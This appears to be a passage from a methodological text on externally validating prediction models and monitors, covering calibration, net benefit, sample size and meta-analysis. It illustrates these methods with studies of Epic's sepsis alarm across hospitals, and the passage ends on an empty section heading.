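A monitor is well calibrated if, of the cases to which it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% turn out to be dangerous. To measure calibration, testers convert each predicted probability *p* into log-odds:

*L* = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

They then fit two logistic regressions to the outcomes in the new data, where P is the probability that a case is dangerous:

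ln( P / (1 − P) ) = *a* + *L*

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = *c* + *b*·*L*

The number *a* is the calibration intercept, also called calibration-in-the-large, and its ideal value is 0. A negative value means the monitor overestimates the danger on average. The observed odds are e^*a* times the predicted odds, so the intercept of −0.05 that Gao and colleagues report means the observed odds were about 5% lower than predicted. A predicted risk of 30% would correspond to a real risk of 29%.

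*b* is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of overfitted models. For example, if *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a real risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a real risk of 25%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together. Gao and colleagues report a slope of 0.95 (0.89 to 1.01).

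A model can predict the total number of events accurately and still have a poor calibration slope, or the reverse. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients, on another 38,642. The number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction, but the slope was 0.72 because the model overestimated the risk for patients whose predicted risk was highest. In their other example, a model of breast cancer recurrence had a slope of 1.10, with a confidence interval that included 1, but 27% more patients had a recurrence than it predicted.

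They therefore insist on a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk. Many researchers instead divide patients into ten equal groups and plot one point for each. In the heart attack example, nine of the ten points fell below a predicted risk of 20% and the last averaged about 40%, so the points gave no information about the range where the model was worst. Riley and colleagues also reject the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a popular check of calibration, because its result depends on arbitrary groups and does not show the size or direction of the error.

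Another check casts some doubt on the calibration results of Gao and colleagues. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Theirs was 0.191 at the second hospital. Low blood pressure occurred in 22% of patients there, so predicting 22% for everyone would have given 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.172. A well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.82 should score well below that, so the Brier score is hard to reconcile with the calibration slope and intercept.

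These measures require a score that is meant as a probability. The Epic sepsis score and the raw outputs of many language model monitors are not, so someone must first fit a function that converts them to probabilities.

### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the two kinds of error according to how much harm each does:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and *n* the number of cases. The threshold probability *t* is the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. At the 10% threshold that doctors often use with the ovarian tumour model, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel one correct alarm. Testers compare the model's net benefit with that of acting on every case and that of acting on none, which is zero. A decision curve plots net benefit against *t*.

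In the Michigan test, the Epic sepsis model raised 843 correct alarms and 6,128 false ones over 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. If staff would accept ten false alarms to catch one case, each false alarm counts as a tenth of a correct one, and the net benefit is (843 − 613)/38,455, or 0.006. This is equivalent to six correct alarms per 1,000 stays and no false ones. Checking every patient would have a net benefit of −0.027, so the alarm is the better choice.

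If staff would accept 20 false alarms per case, the alarm has a net benefit of 0.014, compared with 0.020 for checking everyone. If they would accept only five, the alarm's net benefit is negative and they would do better to ignore it. Using the alarm is better than both checking everyone and ignoring it only when the acceptable number is between about 7 and 17. These figures overstate the alarm's value, because its net benefit includes patients whom doctors were already treating.

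A badly calibrated model can still be useful. At every threshold, the heart attack model that Riley and colleagues tested had a higher net benefit than treating everyone, because its estimates were accurate between 5% and 10%, where doctors are more likely to need them. At thresholds below 38%, the breast cancer model was no better than treating everyone. Riley and colleagues want testers to agree on the relevant thresholds with clinicians and patients before the analysis.

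A positive net benefit alone is an easy standard to meet. Gao and colleagues report one at thresholds from 10% to 45%, but treating every patient at the second hospital would also have had a positive net benefit at any threshold below 22%.

### How many cases a test needs

A small validation study can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies of a covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, and assumed that the model's predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, estimates of the real risk ranged from 0 to about 30% across the studies. At a predicted risk of 90%, they ranged from about 60% to 100%.

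The traditional advice on sample size is a rule of thumb. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset and concluded that a validation study needs at least 100 events (cases with the outcome), and ideally 200 or more. The rule as usually stated also requires 100 cases without the outcome, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve.

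The rule ignores how widely the predictions are spread, which also affects precision. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found calculations based on simulation more reliable. In the approach that Riley and colleagues now recommend, the testers decide how wide a confidence interval they can tolerate and solve for *n*. A 95% interval is about 2 × 1.96 standard errors (SE) wide. If φ is the proportion of cases with the outcome, O/E is the ratio of observed to expected events, and *A* is the expected AUROC, the standard errors for a well-calibrated model are approximately:

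SE of ln(O/E) = √[ (1 − φ) / (*n*φ) ]

SE of the slope = 1 / √[ *n* · mean(*p*(1 − *p*)) · *V* ]

SE of the AUROC = √{ *A*(1 − *A*) · [ 1 + (*n*/2 − 1)·( (1 − *A*)/(2 − *A*) + *A*/(1 + *A*) ) ] / ( *n*²φ(1 − φ) ) }

Here *V* is the variance of the log-odds *L*, with each case weighted by *p*(1 − *p*). A fourth calculation gives the sample size for net benefit, and the study needs the largest of the four.

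For the covid-19 model, Riley and colleagues expected 43% of patients to deteriorate and an AUROC of 0.77. They wanted intervals no wider than 0.22 for O/E, 0.3 for the slope and 0.1 for the AUROC. The formulas give 423 patients for O/E, 949 for the slope and 347 for the AUROC, so the study needs 949 patients, of whom about 408 would deteriorate. The old rule of 100 events would have allowed a study with 233 patients, in which the interval for the slope would have run from roughly 0.7 to 1.3.

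For an alarm with a fixed threshold, a similar calculation applies to each error rate. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, a tester needs about 246 dangerous cases. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample would need about 246,000 prompts. A small sample of harmless cases can also hide a high false positive rate. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 100 harmless prompts could still have a false positive rate of 3%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

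### Leaving out one source at a time

Developers with data from several hospitals could keep one back for testing, but they would lose its patients for development and learn about only one site. Leave-one-source-out validation, which medical statisticians call internal-external cross-validation, uses all the data for both purposes:

1. Group the cases by source, such as hospital, country or dataset.
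2. Set one source aside.
3. Repeat every development step on the remaining sources, including the choice of inputs and any tuning.
4. Test the resulting model on the source left out, and record its discrimination and calibration with confidence intervals.
5. Do the same for each of the other sources.
6. Examine the average performance and how much it varies.
7. Build the final model on all the data.

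*Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* (Das, Kundu and Tanny, 2026) applied this to 1,782 patients from four hospitals in Bangladesh. Its model predicted whether the records listed a patient as having died. The inputs left out the hospital's name because a model can't learn anything about a hospital missing from its training data.

| Hospital left out | Patients | Deaths | AUROC |
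|---|---|---|---|
| United | 443 | 191 | 0.777 |
| National Institute of Cancer Research | 470 | 204 | 0.722 |
| Square | 436 | 186 | 0.766 |
| Evercare | 433 | 189 | 0.755 |

A model built and tested on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.769. When Das and colleagues combined the predictions for the left-out hospitals, the AUROC was 0.753, with a calibration slope of 0.91 and an intercept of −0.03. In the tenth of patients with the highest predictions, the model predicted that 83% would die, and 79% did. But at a threshold of 20%, its net benefit was 0.299, hardly better than the 0.290 from treating everyone as high-risk.

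This was an easy test because all four hospitals were in the same city, had mortality between 42.7% and 43.6%, and came from one ready-made public dataset. Collins and colleagues describe a much larger test of the ISARIC 4C covid-19 model discussed above. Its developers used data from 74,944 patients, left out each of nine UK regions in turn, and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.77.

As with a retrained probe, the results describe the development procedure rather than the final model, and they are a guide only to sources like those in the study.

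### Transfer in one direction and the other

With only two sources, leave-one-source-out validation means training on A and testing on B, then the reverse, and the two results can differ. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* (Sumsion, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that finds patients with heart failure from doctors' notes, diagnosis codes and prescriptions. The study used 1,400 notes from each of two hospitals, Massachusetts General and Beth Israel Deaconess. Training on Massachusetts General and testing on Beth Israel gave an AUROC of 0.927 (0.908 to 0.944), and the reverse gave 0.968 (0.957 to 0.976).

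Reversing the direction changes both the model and the test cases, so there are two possible explanations. Beth Israel's notes may be harder to classify, whatever the classifier was trained on, or they may be better training material. Training and testing a classifier within Beth Israel would help to separate these explanations. If the AUROC there were also about 0.93, its notes would probably be harder, but if it were about 0.97, the transfer from Massachusetts General would explain the lower score.

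The samples also differed in ways largely unrelated to the hospitals. The Massachusetts General notes came from 1,398 patients, while the Beth Israel notes came from only 428, and one group of 350 Beth Israel notes came from 41 patients. Notes about the same patient resemble each other, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent is too narrow.

### The average site and the next site

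After testing a monitor at several sites, researchers need to separate real differences between sites from sampling error. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true performance at each site comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The measured performance at site *k* is its true performance plus sampling error, with standard error *s*ₖ. The estimate of μ is an average of the measured performances, with site *k* weighted by 1/(*s*ₖ² + τ²). Analysts usually convert AUROCs to log-odds first, so that no result can exceed 1.

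To estimate heterogeneity, they first calculate *Q*, the sum of each site's squared distance from the average divided by *s*ₖ², using an average with weights of 1/*s*ₖ². If *K* sites differ only by chance, *Q* should be about *K* − 1. I-squared is the share of the observed variation that chance does not account for:

I² = ( *Q* − (*K* − 1) ) / *Q*, or 0 if this is negative

A 95% prediction interval estimates the range in which the true performance at the next site will fall:

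μ̂ ± *t*ₖ₋₂ · √( τ² + SE(μ̂)² )

Here μ̂ is the estimated mean and *t*ₖ₋₂ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's *t* distribution with *K* − 2 degrees of freedom. The confidence interval for the mean leaves out the τ² term, so its width approaches zero as the number of sites grows. The prediction interval's width does not approach zero, because it includes τ², which reflects real differences between sites.

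For the four Dhaka hospitals, the mean AUROC is 0.756, with a confidence interval from about 0.73 to 0.78. These figures use standard errors approximated from the numbers of patients and deaths, and omit the conversion to log-odds. *Q* is 3.2, close to the 3 expected by chance, and I² is only 5%. The prediction interval is nevertheless wider, from 0.70 to 0.81, because with four sites *t* is 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96.

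I² can rise with sample size even when the spread in performance stays the same, so it is easy to misread as a measure of how much performance varies. If each Dhaka hospital had supplied ten times as many patients and the AUROCs had stayed the same, I² would be about 90%.

Van Calster and colleagues give an example with much more heterogeneity in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Researchers tested a model that predicts death from covid-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, with a prediction interval from 0.63 to 0.87. The average ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.65, with a prediction interval from 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model might therefore predict more than four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

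### Case mix or a wrong model

If AUROC drops at a new site, the monitor may be worse at judging cases there, or the cases may be harder to tell apart. In 2015, Thomas Debray and colleagues proposed a three-step framework for distinguishing these explanations. Researchers measure how similar the original and new datasets are, measure the monitor's performance on the new one, and interpret the two results together.

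In the first step, the testers train a second classifier to predict whether a case came from the development data or the validation data. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* describes the usual version, a logistic regression called a membership model, which uses all the predictors and the outcome. Its AUROC is close to 0.5 when the datasets are alike and high when they differ.

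| | Monitor's AUROC holds up | Monitor's AUROC drops |
|---|---|---|
| **Datasets alike** | The result is reproducible, but may not extend to other populations | Suspect chance or overfitting |
| **Datasets differ** | The monitor transfers to a different population | Suspect case mix, a wrong model, or both |

The bottom right cell needs more work. One way to continue is to calculate the AUROC that the monitor would have at the new site if all its predicted risks were correct. Over all pairs of cases *i* and *j*, this is

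expected AUROC = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ) · [*p*ᵢ > *p*ⱼ] / Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ)

where the square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. For the hospital in the covariate shift example, whose patients have risks of 20% or 30%, it is 0.57. If the observed AUROC is also 0.57, case mix accounts for the whole drop. If it is 0.52, the predictions are probably wrong, and a calibration slope well below 1 would support that conclusion. A slope near 1 with a poor intercept points to a simpler fault, which recalibration at the new site may fix.

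Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that tested 104 models of cardiovascular disease on new data. The models' median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients, known as case mix, raised the second figure to 0.68, so case mix accounted for about a third of the drop. The new data came from clinical trials, whose patients are often more alike than patients in general.

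The membership model resembles the classifier that Ben-David and colleagues used to estimate the distance between product reviews. Like that classifier, it may distinguish two datasets by features that don't affect the monitor, such as punctuation. Two collections of prompts nearly always differ in such features, so a high membership AUROC is much less informative for text than for a short list of medical measurements.

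### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Two sets of guidelines cover how researchers report and appraise these studies. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist of 27 items to report in a paper on a clinical prediction model, whether the model uses regression or machine learning. For an external validation, the items include the source and dates of the data, the criteria for including patients, the definition of the outcome, the reason for the sample size, the handling of missing data, and how the new data differ from the development data. The paper should also give performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. Other items cover fairness, patient involvement, and access to the data and code.

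PROBAST+AI (2025), the successor to PROBAST, helps readers judge whether a study's results are trustworthy and relevant to their own setting. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions fall into four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis.

Complete reporting does not guarantee correct results. Gao and colleagues filled in the TRIPOD+AI checklist, but their Brier score is still puzzling. Reviews that use PROBAST tend to give poor ratings. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* examined seven models for patients who develop peritonitis, an abdominal infection, during dialysis, and rated five at high risk of bias and two at unclear risk. None of the papers reported calibration completely. The review counted one of the seven models as externally validated, but a looser definition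 would have counted three.

### Whether external validation should be compulsory

Some journals refuse to publish a new clinical model unless the paper includes an external validation. Collins and colleagues call this stance "outdated and misinformed". They argue that it encourages developers to use whatever second dataset is convenient, even if it is too small or does not represent anyone who will use the model, or to split their own data and call one part external. They would prefer developers to use all their data to build the model, check it by resampling or by leaving out one source at a time, and leave external validation to later studies, preferably by other people.

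Van Calster and colleagues also question the requirement, because developers may report a favourable result from one setting and omit the rest. They object to calling any model "validated", since even one that has performed well at dozens of sites might fail at the next one or in a few years' time. They also criticise the criteria that researchers use to declare success. One is an AUROC above 0.7. Another is a confidence interval that includes the original AUROC, which a tiny study can easily meet because its interval is wide.

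The best argument for the requirement comes from facts that Collins and colleagues themselves report. Few external validations appear after a model's first publication, journals show little interest in them, and developers have little reason to publish bad results. If the first paper doesn't contain a test on outside data, there may never be one. A convenient dataset can also expose a serious failure even if it doesn't represent the target population. For example, the XLM-RoBERTa safety classifier was clearly unreliable, because its score fell by almost half on a competition's data.

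The two sides disagree mainly about what a first publication needs. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that a hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, then monitor it over time. For publication, when a developer has data from several varied sources, holding out each source in turn for testing seems a better requirement than a single external test. A developer with only one source can't do that, and a borrowed dataset may be the only outside check available before release.

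## Sepsis alarms tested hospital by hospital

Epic Systems developed the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, which did not include Michigan Medicine. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Wong, Otles and colleagues then published what they described as the first independent validation, which found an AUROC of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

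Later tests suggest that much of the gap depends on how researchers define sepsis and which of the model's scores they count, so a failure to transfer to Michigan's patients may not fully explain it.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan result, saying the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning a hospital needs before it switches the model on (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic also said the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one with fewer false alarms.

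The complaint about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the alarm already missed two thirds of sepsis cases at 6 and would miss more at 7 or 8. The AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. A threshold of 6 wasn't an odd choice either. Michigan's own operations committee chose it for alerting staff, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

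Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis, set off the alarm and had not received antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases and one in 38 patients with an alarm. Whether the alarms are worthwhile depends on how long it takes to check a patient and whether they would have led to earlier treatment.

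Epic has a better case on its definition of sepsis, which it based on billing codes and the timing of clinicians' actions. In a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company pointed out that Sepsis-3, the current international consensus definition, did not exist when it developed the first model. The Michigan team had not used Sepsis-3 either. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening in organ function. When researchers apply it to hospital records, they usually treat an order for a body fluid culture combined with antibiotics as a sign of suspected infection.

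### Alarms that follow the doctor

The first Epic model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, the score rises at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2 pm. A standard test counts this as a correct prediction made almost two hours early, although the doctor had already suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage.

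To measure its effect, the researchers calculated the model's performance on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020 three times, each time with a different cut-off for which scores counted. They took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised possible sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
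|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before both the criteria and any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Epic's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83 lies between the first two rows, so the same model, on the same patients, can score better than Epic claimed or much worse. The original gap is therefore poor evidence about whether Michigan's patients were the problem.

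The third row is the most relevant to a doctor who wants a warning. In 85% of stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria, and the model's scores before the first order were no better than guessing. But earlier scores are also based on less information, so antibiotics and other orders may not explain the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues checked this with their own simple model, which ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they moved to the stricter cut-off, while Epic's fell by 0.15. More than half of Epic's drop might therefore have occurred even if the model hadn't relied on what doctors did.

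Late alarms were also a problem in Houston. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. In visits with both sepsis and an alarm, half of the alarms came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero. The alarm appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, so some of the delay may come from clinicians opening charts late rather than from the score.

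The Houston team report a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alarm. That calculation leaves out 1,703 sepsis visits in which an alarm appeared at some other time. Counting those as misses reduces the sensitivity to 10%.

### The same model at nine hospitals

Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested the first version at nine hospitals in one network, on more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. They later gave the results for each hospital to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), who published them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

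| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

All nine hospitals had AUROCs below Epic's range. Their mean is 0.65, close to the Michigan result, with a standard deviation of 0.069. Because the samples are very large, chance explains almost none of this spread, so 0.069 is a reasonable estimate of τ, the standard deviation of true performance between hospitals.

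The standard error of the mean is 0.069/√9, or 0.023, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.70. The prediction interval for the next hospital is much wider:

0.653 ± 2.36 · √( 0.069² + 0.023² ) = 0.653 ± 0.172

The prediction interval for the AUROC runs from 0.48 to 0.83, or from 0.47 to 0.80 if the AUROCs are first converted to log-odds. The alarm at the next hospital might therefore be useless or as good as Epic claimed, and the nine results aren't enough to tell which. A manager who saw only the confidence interval would expect a mediocre alarm.

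Even this interval may be too narrow for hospitals elsewhere, because the nine hospitals belong to one network. A later test of the same model at four separate health systems found AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, with the highest just outside the interval. That test used a different definition of sepsis and included patients who only visited the emergency department, so its results aren't directly comparable.

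Epic's sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. This is plausible but unfortunate, since those hospitals have fewer sepsis cases to catch.

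The evidence linking AUROC to sepsis rates is weaker than the 800,000 encounters might suggest, because it depends mostly on two of the nine hospitals. The correlation is −0.80 across all nine, but only about −0.2 without hospitals A and B, which may be unusual in other ways.

### Version 2 and local tuning

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, and lets a hospital fine-tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

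*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. In a Microsoft Teams meeting, two Epic employees gave the researchers the company's own figures, which were AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The researchers found a wider range, from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

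| Health system | Encounters | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Two of the four systems did better than Epic had reported, so an outside test does not always produce a lower figure than the vendor's. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site.

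The thresholds varied much more than the AUROCs. Epic recommends starting with a threshold of 25, which would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold might not notice for months that it was too high, because missed cases don't produce alarms.

All four systems had fine-tuned the model on their own historical data before the test. The study therefore tested four related models, each on later patients from the system that had tuned it. This is not an external validation by the strict definition, because each system helped develop its own copy of the model. The results are a guide to what another hospital might get if it also tuned the model, and the researchers say they can't comment on how the untuned version performs.

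Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. At three hospitals near Boston, its AUROC was 0.86 when each stay counted once, within the range of the tuned copies. Tuning may therefore do little to improve the ranking of patients, but one untuned result from a different health system is not enough to be sure. Finding out would require testing both versions on the same patients.

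The researchers also had to exclude many sepsis cases. Epic considers version 2's scores unreliable in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, so the researchers discarded those scores. This left no usable score for patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These excluded patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, 20% at MetroHealth, 15% in Oregon and 10% at Emory.

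If these patients counted as missed, the sensitivity at the chosen thresholds would be about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory instead of 60%. No alarm could have given much warning for someone who arrived with sepsis, so leaving them out is fair for judging how well the scores work, but misleading for a hospital that wants to know what share of its sepsis cases the alarm will catch. The share also depends on how quickly the laboratory returns results, which has nothing to do with the model.

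The alarms were live during the test, which may have made them look more accurate. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a doctor who responds to an alarm by ordering both makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2. But the hospitals were already using version 1's alarms, so this comparison can't rule out an effect that both versions share.

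### Counting stays or counting predictions

The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so evaluators have to decide what counts as one prediction. An encounter-level test counts each hospital visit once, using the highest score before sepsis, or before discharge if the patient didn't develop sepsis. A prediction-level test counts every score separately and checks whether sepsis followed within a fixed time. If a patient has one high score on Monday and develops sepsis on Friday, the encounter-level test records a success. With a 12-hour limit, the prediction-level test records a false alarm on Monday, and a series of misses if the scores before Friday's onset were low.

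The choice made a large difference in the four-system study.

| Health system | AUROC, each encounter counted once | AUROC, sepsis within 4 hours of a score | AUROC, sepsis at any time in the stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Emory ranked above Oregon in the first two columns but below it in the third. With a 12-hour limit, staff would deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alarms, but most of those that remained were false.

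Tuttle and colleagues found an even bigger difference in 31,951 stays during which the model ran without showing staff its scores. The AUROC was 0.86 at the encounter level, with six false alarms for every correct one, and 0.62 at the prediction level, with 24. When the researchers simulated silencing alarms for eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

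Encounter-level results can mislead because patients who stay longer have more chances to get a high score. If the scores were independent random numbers, the highest of *n* scores would exceed the highest of *m* with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). At Tuttle's hospitals, a patient with sepsis could have up to 32 scores in the eight hours that counted, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed 4.7 hours and had about 19. A worthless model could therefore have an AUROC of up to 32/51, or 0.63.

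The bias can also lower the AUROC. In the version 2 study at Michigan, sepsis typically began after 8.7 hours, or about 35 scores, while other patients stayed about 17 hours, or 67 scores. A model that scored patients at random would have an AUROC of 35/102, or 0.34. The true effect is smaller because real scores taken 15 minutes apart are similar. Still, encounter-level AUROCs from hospitals with different lengths of stay aren't strictly comparable. The bias probably isn't the main reason Michigan's AUROC is lower than MetroHealth's, since a similar gap remains in the 4-hour results.

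Prediction-level tests have a complication too, because sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after patients arrive. Researchers who pool all the scores therefore credit the model for ranking new arrivals above patients on their fourth day. Tuttle and colleagues instead compared patients at the same hour of their stay and averaged the results, which may be why their 0.62 is so far below the prediction-level figures from the four systems. Counting encounters makes sense if an alarm puts a patient on a watch list for the whole stay, while counting predictions is better if each alarm calls a nurse to the bedside. A company whose monitor scores every message in a conversation has to make the same choice between counting conversations and counting messages.

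### One model, three definitions and several kinds of patient

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the definition of sepsis affects a model's performance. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, trained version 2 locally on about 250,000 encounters from 2023 and tested it silently on 198,494 from 2024. They then applied three definitions of sepsis to the same encounters.

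| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Medicare's measure of hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The difference of 0.09 between the top and bottom rows is almost as large as the difference between Michigan and MetroHealth. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, even though it was trained on Sepsis-3 labels. SEP-1 depends on abnormal vital signs and blood results, so it may pick out fewer but more obvious cases.

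The kind of patient mattered even more. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. These patients are easy to rank below the sick ones, so including them raises the overall AUROC. At the prediction level with an 8-hour limit, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Age has a similar effect. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the encounter-level AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69.

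Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that version 2 is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. This may explain part of the variation between the four health systems. At Emory and MetroHealth, the median visit lasted about five hours, which suggests that most patients went home from the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon supplied data from large referral hospitals, where patients stayed longer and more of the sepsis began after admission.

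Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' actions than the earlier version. When Wong, Currey and colleagues ignored all scores after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they ignored scores after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they ignored scores after the first lactate order. The two studies don't fully agree, so a hospital that wants early warnings should run this check on its own data.

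### Sepsis Watch in Ohio and American models in Berlin

Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system from Duke University Hospital, is the best example of a sepsis alarm that transferred well. It combines fixed information such as age with changing information such as vital signs and medication, and updates each patient's risk every hour. Valan and colleagues tested it at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Their data, described in *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, covered 205,005 encounters, and the AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

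That is a spread of 0.05 across four sites, compared with 0.18 across the nine hospitals that used Epic's first version. Sepsis Watch still worked after moving from a university hospital to a community system. But all four sites were emergency departments, where sepsis models tend to do best, and they belonged to one organisation. MetroHealth, also in Ohio, got an AUROC of 0.92 from Epic's version 2. The Summa result can't show whether Sepsis Watch would do as well on the wards of a large referral hospital.

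A test in Germany had a much worse result. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes models trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital, and applied to BerlinICU, a dataset from several German intensive care units. According to a secondary summary of the study, the AUROC was 0.84 on MIMIC-IV and 0.67 on BerlinICU.

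A drop of 0.17 is large, and it was not measured against a vendor's marketing figure. The new patients were in another country, where doctors may order different tests and staff may record them differently. The models were trained on one hospital's data, which probably made them more likely to learn local habits. They were research models, so the result does not describe an alarm that a hospital had tuned and installed.

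The Berlin study is mainly about how the scoring method changes the result. The researchers compared results based on scores at a fixed time before sepsis, the highest score in each stay, and all scores throughout the stay. A comparison between Boston and Berlin is therefore fair only if both use the same method, and the drop of 0.17 should not be compared directly with the 0.05 spread at Summa.

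### Which differences have a known cause

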